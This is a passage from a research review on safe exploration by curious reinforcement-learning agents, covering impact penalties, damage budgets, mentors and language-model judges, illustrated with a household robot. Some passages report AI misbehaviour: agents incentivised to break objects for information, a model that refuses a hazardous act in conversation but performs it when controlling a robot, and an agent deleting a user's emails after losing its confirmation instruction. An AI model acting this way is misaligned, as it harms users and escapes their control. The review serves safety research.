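Surprisingly, a penalty can raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it also guided the agent's learning, but they did not establish this. They also could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one. They tested the agents on their training boards, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different boards. On two of the three tasks without random cells, agents with the simple starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents but earned less reward. With random cells, they usually earned no reward.

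When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar "inaction trap": agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome never succeeded at the task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ. Their method for language-model agents keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers' scores, and it raises λ after each failure.

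### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method turns the penalty into a reward. After the current task, the agent might receive any of a range of future tasks in the same surroundings, so it earns extra reward for being able to do them:

$$r_{aux}(s)=\lambda\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Each future task is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V<sub>i</sub>(s) is how well the agent could do it from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If all 200 states of the flat are equally likely goals and travel time doesn't matter, the sum is 1 while the vase is whole and 0.5 once it is broken.

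This reward would again make the robot take the resident's toast, since some future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a world without randomness, they replace V<sub>i</sub>(s) with the smaller of V<sub>i</sub>(s) and V<sub>i</sub>(s′). They prove that with this change and no task reward, following the baseline is optimal for an agent in such a world. They also show that the incentives are then the same as those of relative reachability. This has a drawback, because an agent penalised with the discounted form of relative reachability put the vase back on the belt when the penalty used the inaction baseline.

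With exact calculations, the agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other grid worlds. In one of these, a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent without the extra reward caused two side effects per episode. A puzzle with three boxes was too large for the exact method, but a neural network that estimated the values reduced side effects there from three to about one per episode.

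### When a penalty meets a curiosity bonus

No published study appears to have tested relative reachability, AUP or future tasks on an agent driven by curiosity. The formulas do give some idea of what would happen. With both terms, the reward is

$$r=e+\beta i-\lambda d$$

If dropping the vase yields 1 bit of information and breaks it, the robot gains β and loses λd. It therefore has a reason to break the vase whenever β exceeds λd, which is half of λ when d is 0.5.

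The information gain fades after one trial and the damage stays, but the stepwise baseline penalises the robot only at the moment of change. The penalty therefore has to outweigh the first bonus, which is the largest. The inaction baseline would also penalise the robot by 0.5λ at every later step, for a discounted total of 50λ with γ = 0.99. This makes the penalty for damaging the vase a hundred times larger, but it also brings back the incentive to offset.

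In a flat with 40 kinds of breakable object, the robot can gain 40 bits. Relative reachability penalises the first breakage by λ/2, the second by λ/4, the third by λ/8 and so on, so the total penalty for breaking one of each kind is less than λ. If the robot plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to break all 40 whenever β exceeds λ/40, even if no single breakage would have been worthwhile at the start.

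Raising λ helps only up to a point. Once the resident has taken the parcel, the robot can't get it back, so the delivery may put half of all states out of reach as well. In that case, the penalty for delivering exceeds the reward of 1 if λ is above 2. To protect all 40 objects and still deliver the parcel, designers would have to keep β below 0.05.

They could also limit the bonus directly. *CDE* (2025) caps its perplexity bonus for language models relative to the original reward, so the bonus can never turn a negative reward into a positive one. A cap like this could protect the vase. But the delivery robot's task reward is zero almost everywhere, so a cap set at a fixed multiple of that reward would leave the robot with almost no bonus for exploring.

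*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives strictly, with a version of AUP fourth and the task last. The weights are so far apart that no amount of task reward can outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked objective. A bounded curiosity bonus ranked last would therefore never justify breaking a vase. Applied strictly, though, the ranking would also rule out impacts that the task requires, such as breaking an egg to make an omelette.

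The closest experiment used a much simpler penalty, for sudden increases in force. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) used it to train a five-fingered robot hand, in simulation and in reality. In simulation, an agent rewarded only for surprise produced peak impacts of 5 to 15 newtons in each run. Adding the penalty reduced them to between 0 and 5 newtons.

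Huang and colleagues then gave the hand the task of pressing a block. With the task reward and the penalty but no curiosity, the hand learned to avoid touching anything, because it encountered the penalty before it found the reward. Rewarding ordinary surprise did not solve this, since the hand explored unusual finger positions instead of the block. Rewarding errors in predicting the penalty did work, with a bonus that shrank where the force was high. They explain that without this restriction, the agent would have accepted strong impacts as long as they were hard to predict.

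This is encouraging evidence that curiosity and a penalty can work together, and that curiosity can even keep a penalised agent from becoming inactive. But the hand could detect an impact as soon as it happened, whereas a robot needs a model of what it could still do to detect that it has lost the ability to put flowers in a vase.

### Learning what cannot be undone

The robot has to learn that model, and a curious robot learns by trying things. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability agent started by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and added connections as it observed them. Until such a robot has walked back out of the kitchen, it is penalised for entering as if that were irreversible, like breaking the vase. Early on, the penalty would discourage everything new, and therefore curiosity in general. AUP would have the opposite problem if its estimates started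 at zero. The robot would then expect no reward from any auxiliary goal, with or without the vase, so it would receive no penalty for breaking it.

In the experiments, agents corrected such errors by causing damage. Turner and colleagues' grid-world agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes, and nothing stopped them from wedging the crate or bumping into the person. The SafeLife agent took 1.1 million steps before its penalty applied, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. In the flat, curiosity would also draw the robot towards the actions whose results it can't yet predict.

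Krakovna and colleagues leave harm during learning to other methods. Treating that harm separately works less well for a curious agent, which may keep exploring after training.

Saisubramanian and colleagues trace many side effects to models that leave out parts of the environment. More experience doesn't help in these cases. If the robot's description of the flat records where each object is but not whether it is cracked, the robot will never be penalised for cracking a vase.

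The best solution is probably to give the robot knowledge from elsewhere, such as a simulator or recordings of other robots. This lets the robot calculate the penalty correctly and reduces how much it expects to learn. If it is 99% sure that the vase would break, it expects to learn only 0.08 bits from dropping it, so it will do so only if β is more than six times as large as λ, instead of half as large.

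### Harm that leaves every state reachable

In Turner and colleagues' grid world, bumping into the person removed them from the grid. The penalty covered this, as it covered getting a crate stuck in a corner, because both changed what the agent could do later. Many harms to people have no such effect. If the robot wakes the resident at three in the morning, she can sleep again the next night, so every state remains reachable and undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. A future-tasks reward would not reflect the resident's distress either, unless her distress reduced what the robot could do afterwards.

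*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and future tasks protect "the agent's own options". Suppose the robot locks the resident in the bathroom and keeps the key. It can let her out at any time, so it has lost no options and the penalty is close to zero, even though she has lost nearly all of hers. A penalty based on her reachable states would register this, but designers would then need a model of what she can do, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

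Loss of privacy is harder to penalise. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) warns that agents may remember things their users would rather they didn't, and pass them on to other people or to companies. If the robot reads the resident's letters and puts them back, every object in the flat is where it was, so a penalty that measures only the positions of objects would miss the intrusion. Designers could count the robot's memory as part of the state, so that after reading a letter the robot could not return to the state of not having read it. But the penalty would then apply to anything the robot learned and could not forget, whether it was the contents of a letter or the layout of the kitchen, and would directly oppose any reward for information gain.

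Some recent work penalises harm to people directly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts an action's harm rate, measured against a reference action, from its expected outcome. One example is surgery, which may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would. Such a penalty could count keeping the resident awake or reading their letters as harm, provided that someone had included sleep and privacy in the measure of how well the resident is doing.

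## Restricting exploration through constraints, mentors and human judgement

A penalty discourages a curious robot from causing damage, but the robot will still cause it if the expected reward from learning outweighs the penalty. Designers can instead restrict exploration by setting a limit on total harm that applies regardless of reward, having the robot hand over to a person in unfamiliar situations, or using human judgement to decide what is worth exploring.

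### A budget for damage

In a constrained problem, harm has its own cost c, separate from the reward, and a policy's expected total cost over an episode must stay within a budget B:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B$$

Suppose the constraint counts only broken vases and limits them to an average of B = 0.01 per delivery. If pushing past the vase always breaks it, the delivery robot has to go through the kitchen at least 99 times in 100, however much reward or information it could gain in the hall. But this still allows about three broken vases in 300 deliveries.

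A robot may also ignore its budget during training and respect it only afterwards. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) have the agent explore without any reward and then use the data to plan a policy that meets the constraints. The exploration itself is unconstrained, so the robot may break any number of vases during it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for a stricter standard, under which every policy the agent tries has to be safe. It also replaces the average with a limit that applies at every step. A vase sliding off a tray has not broken yet, but the robot may already be unable to save it, so the robot has to check that it can stay within the limit forever, not only at the next step.

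An agent that knows nothing at the start cannot meet this standard, because its first move might break the vase. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* therefore assumes that the agent already has a safe baseline policy, such as the kitchen route, with an expected cost at least κ below the budget. The paper's method, SWEET, estimates each policy's cost from the data so far, adds a margin for error and rules out any policy whose total exceeds the budget. At first the margins are so wide that only the baseline is permitted. As the margins shrink, the agent runs whichever permitted policy it is most uncertain about. With high probability, no policy it runs has an expected cost above the budget, and afterwards it can plan for any reward function.

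A guarantee for every reward function seemed to require breaking the vase, and it still does. SWEET can stay within an average by behaving safely 99 times in 100 and destructively the other time. The proof uses mixtures of this kind to show that the agent's model becomes accurate even for policies that exceed the budget. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the number of episodes is at most about

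$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

where Δ is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The bound without constraints is HS<sup>2</sup>A/ε<sup>2</sup>, so the "nearly no additional" in the title is true only if Δ and κ count as constants. With a budget of 0.01 and a kitchen route that never breaks anything, Δ is 0.01 and the bound is more than 10,000 times as large. A robot that used its whole budget over that many episodes would break more than 100 vases for every episode in the unconstrained bound. A real run might need far fewer episodes, but a limit on the damage per episode does not limit the total.

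*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind most results that guarantee zero violations: the violation at any one step has an upper limit, and the agent knows how far its baseline stays within the constraint. The first assumption is reasonable for damage to a vase, which has a price, but much harder to accept for harm to the resident.

### Exploring outwards from a safe start

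*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses curiosity to find out what is safe. Its agent also starts with at least one safe policy, and its intrinsic reward is its epistemic uncertainty about how the world works. It considers only policies that would stay within the budget under the worst model that still fits the data, and picks the one that should take it through the most uncertain situations. What it learns there rules out some of the worst models, so more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the task reward.

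The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that a small change in what the robot does changes the result only slightly, and that the robot knows a limit on how fast results can change. This assumption is hard to meet for a vase near the edge of a shelf, where a few millimetres can determine whether it falls. The limit would have to be so high that the robot could add only policies almost identical to ones it already knew to be safe, so it would learn very slowly. The theorem also guarantees a nearly optimal policy, but only among those the robot can reach by adding policies in this way.

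As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The agent incurred no safety penalties during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on its average prediction instead of the worst case broke the limits. The agent's caution lowered its final reward. In harder tasks with camera images, a neural network with random starting weights could not tell what was safe, so the researchers gave every agent 200,000 warm-up steps in which harm went unpenalised. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the comparison methods, but still did so sometimes. The warm-up was under 5% of the data, but at one step per second it would last more than two days in the flat.

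Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid such a warm-up by relying on a cautious policy from a simulator or from old recordings. Their method, SOOPER, lets the robot explore until the cautious policy has to take over. Before each action a, it adds up

$$\Phi = \text{cost so far}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a)$$

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the budget is 1, the robot has used 0.3 and the second term is 0.5, the robot may go ahead. If the second term is 0.9, the cautious policy takes over. The robot practises in its own learned model of the world, where each run ends as soon as the cautious policy would step in, so it learns to avoid those situations when it can do better without help.

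Wendl and colleagues trained a real remote-controlled race car this way, with three tyres as obstacles. In five training runs, it reached roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the budget throughout. This evidence is unusually direct because the car learned on the hardware and not only in a simulator. However, the budget was an average, and the car started afresh after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems, and a robot in somebody's flat would face both.

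In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite set of models that fit the data and require a plan to be safe in all of them. If one model in five predicts that the vase will fall, the robot rejects the plan. They constrain epistemic uncertainty instead of adding an exploration bonus, so there is no bonus weight β to set too high. They too tested the method on real robots.

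All these methods need someone to define the cost. A robot could do without one if it avoided whatever it cannot undo. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to estimate what is irreversible in 2021, which *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes. If one state always comes before another in recorded experience, the agent infers that it cannot get back from the second to the first. In recordings from other homes, whole vases always come before broken ones, so the robot can learn that breakage is permanent without breaking anything.

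The method has theoretical support but no formal guarantee on the agent's performance. It also shares the weaknesses of reachability penalties. A robot that avoided everything irreversible would be unable to deliver the parcel and could still wake the resident at night.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that must try everything will eventually cause any accident that stays within its reach. Their alternative, Mentee, never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. It learns about the world and the mentor's behavior from the results.

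The difficult part of the design was deciding when to hand over. Let V<sub>m,k</sub> be the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. Once it has been running for a while, its probability of deferring is close to

$$P(\text{defer})=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big(1,\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big)$$

The fractions in front of the terms add up to 1, so this is an average over stretches of different lengths. Suppose η is 0.1 and the robot has for some time expected the mentor to teach it 2 bits per step. Every term is then 0.2, so the robot defers to the mentor 20% of the time. At 10 bits per step it always defers, and at 0.1 bits per step it defers 1% of the time. Including expectations from a few steps ago makes a long stretch of mentoring more likely to run to its end.

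Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Mentee defers less and less for the same reason that the agent Inq explores less and less, because it has only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts how much reward the mentor's behaviour would bring, and switches to that behaviour if its own brings less. These results require that Mentee initially assign some probability to the true world and to the mentor's actual policy, and that the weight it gives to distant rewards be bounded.

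In the grid experiment with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 6.7% of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than all three agents that explored for themselves. An agent that only imitated the mentor could not have outperformed it. But most real situations lack a mentor who knows every trap, and the experiment does not show what happens when the mentor is mistaken about one.

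Cohen and colleagues claim safety only for Mentee's exploration. Mentee may still generalise badly and walk into a trap while pursuing reward. This would not violate the theorem, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from wherever Mentee has ended up. The comparison also measures both by Mentee's reward, which may not account for the vase.

Some researchers let the mentor veto dangerous actions instead of demonstrating good ones. Cohen and colleagues think vetoes are better where mentors can recognise the danger in time. But they argue that in complicated settings, people may avoid danger only because they never do anything so unfamiliar, and may not recognise it when a machine proposes it. For example, the resident has never put a wet mop in an electrical socket, but she might not realise from a list of motor commands that the robot was about to do so.

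### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell count a mistake that nobody can repair as a catastrophe. At each step t, the agent's payoff μ<sub>t</sub> is its chance of avoiding one, so its chance of getting through T steps is the product of the payoffs. They measure how far the agent falls short of its mentor by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}}-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{agent}}$$

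A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. A mentor with a 99.99% chance at each step has a 90% chance over the same number of steps. The average error per step would obscure this gap, because the two differ by only 0.09 percentage points at each step.

The agent can ask the mentor what to do, and never learns its own payoffs. It decides when to ask by relying on what the paper calls local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a robot that the mentor has shown how to carry a vase across the carpet can probably carry one across the rug, but it should ask when it first encounters stairs.

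Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They also prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the shortfall and the rate of asking both go to zero as T grows. The agent has to know this family in advance, but not how the world works.

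Avoiding catastrophe is easy for a robot that does nothing useful. In their later paper on irreversible worlds, Plaut and colleagues add ordinary reward and prove that an agent can approach its mentor's average reward while asking ever more rarely. Here the agent and the mentor both start from the beginning, so an agent that ruins its own prospects does not get credit for making the best of them. The guarantee is slow to take effect. When a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to

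$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n = 2 and about 4 million times as many when n = 10, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. The result shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but an engineer could not use it to schedule the robot's lessons.

### Mentors who are wrong and questions that cost something

These theorems allow for a mentor who performs badly, but they guarantee only that the agent will match that mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can surpass a poor mentor and reach the best possible reward. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of choosing the best one, so a cautious mentor is better for this purpose than a highly skilled one who occasionally causes damage.

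An expert's consistent errors may harm a learning agent more than random ones. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated agents that learned from unreliable experts. At worst, an expert who chose wrong actions at random left the agent no better off than it would have been without advice. An expert who usually acted as if the world were different could leave the agent worse off, because the agent came to believe the world was that way. A remote operator who thinks the vase is plastic could unintentionally mislead the robot in this way.

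Asking also takes people's time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through the choice for a robot that has just failed at something and has a diagnosis that is right with probability p. The example assumes that a person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. A repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The expected costs are

$$\text{act: } 11-10p \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 6-1.5p$$

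The robot should ask if p is below 0.59. If the penalty for a question is 1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. If a wrong repair destroys something, so that its penalty is 100 instead of 10, and the penalty for a question is 3, the robot should ask unless it is at least 91% sure. The robot also has to estimate p correctly, because an overconfident robot will not ask when it should, even with a good rule.

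Asking for help also takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. A robot that sees a pan of oil catch fire, for example, cannot spend a minute looking for the resident. *Learning to Trust* (2025) gives agents an action for requesting a suggestion. In one of its test problems nothing changes while the agent asks, but in another the agent stands still while the target it is chasing moves on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for language-model agents. An agent that waits to ask may learn whether it needs help, but it may do something irreversible before then.

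### Letting people's interests choose the experiments

Constraints and mentors limit how an agent explores, but neither determines what is worth learning. Rewarding learning progress keeps an agent away from pure noise, but a household still contains many things that are learnable and pointless. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new patterns. They argue that every formula for what is interesting has led to failures like this, and that a language model already captures it better because it is trained on what people write.

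OMNI chooses practice tasks for an agent. It first weights each task by how much the agent's success rate on it has recently changed. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent does well, and the model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001.

In *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game modelled on *Minecraft*, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were far too hard. If the agent progressed equally on the interesting and boring tasks, choosing tasks by progress alone would devote 14% of its practice to the interesting ones. Adding a language model that perfectly distinguished the two would raise that share to 99.4%. Agents trained with OMNI did better in *Crafter* and two other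 simulated worlds than agents that chose tasks at random or by progress alone.

The test was fairly easy for the language model because the researchers made the boring tasks by changing numbers in the interesting ones. They also removed enemies and hunger from the game, so a badly chosen task could waste time but do little harm. OMNI needs a description of the environment and a language model, and it offers no guarantees. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. It then compares each task with the most similar earlier ones and keeps it if it seems interesting, which the paper explains as "novel, surprising, diverse, worthwhile".

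### Interesting is not the same as acceptable

None of those four words means "harmless", although "worthwhile" comes closest. People write at length about car crashes, burglaries and other people's love letters, which are interesting partly because they are private. A language model that has learned what interests people will therefore rate as interesting some things that the resident would hate.

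A language model's judgement would still prevent some damage. A robot rewarded for information gain had a reason to break one object of each of 40 kinds. The model would probably classify smashing a plate as a minor variation on smashing a glass and steer the robot to something else, although this would not protect the first glass. It would also direct the robot away from the television sooner than most curious agents leave it.

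A designer could also ask the language model whether the resident would mind. This seems promising, since the preferences that a language model supplied in *Motif* discouraged agents from killing their pets. But a model that gives a good answer may still act badly. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks in settings that ranged from conversation to control of a simulated robot. One model refused every time to light a candle when asked in conversation, but lit it every time when it controlled the robot. If the same model judges an experiment and then carries it out, designers need to test both its judgement and its actions.

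In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn that models of interestingness may not match human values. They are discussing open-ended AI systems, which never stop producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. Television static doesn't qualify, because nobody learns to predict it. If the observer stops learning, the system will always eventually produce something less predictable. A safety check on what the system does now may therefore not cover what it does later.

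Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting how complicated each new product may be, and having lightweight monitors pass doubtful cases to people. They offer these as research directions, without experiments. The first conflicts with the system's purpose, because a robot that never strays far from familiar behaviour soon runs out of new things to do, unless the safe region grows as ActSafe's does. They accept that novelty, speed and safety trade off against one another, and want designers to make the choice openly.

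They also report a case in which a user told an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program compressed it and lost the instruction. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. A household robot's instruction to consult the resident would need to be stored outside any memory that the robot itself condenses.

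### The vase, the letters and an oxygen tube

If someone has specified a constraint on breakages, it protects the vase best, because it applies to the finished delivery policy as well as to exploration. Mentee would leave the mentor to find out what happens when a vase falls, and OMNI might reject the experiment as pointless. But the delivery robot breaks the vase because doing so saves two steps, and neither Mentee nor OMNI changes the reward that favours this shortcut.

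The resident's letters are harder to protect. A constraint works only if its designer thought of letters and the robot can detect that it is reading one. A robot that learns from the resident may be misled by her example, because she opens her own post every morning and it may conclude that opening envelopes is fine. With a remote mentor, the robot has to send pictures of the flat with each question, so a stranger sees more of the resident each time it asks in the bedroom. A language model would identify reading people's letters as something they object to, but only if somebody asks it about that as well as about what is interesting.

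Suppose, finally, that the resident comes home from hospital with an oxygen tube that trails across the kitchen floor. No constraint covers the tube, so a constrained robot may roll over it without breaking any limit, and the kitchen route that served as its safe baseline is no longer safe. A robot that asks for help in unfamiliar situations has an advantage here, because nobody needs to have foreseen the hazard. But its camera and features must register a thin transparent tube, and its mentor must notice the tube too. Even then, Mentee might not ask, because it defers according to how much it expects to learn, and it may predict with confidence that the tube makes no difference to a delivery. A language model's training data probably covers oxygen tubes, but OMNI would use the model only to choose what to try next, and the model might well suggest the new object on the floor.
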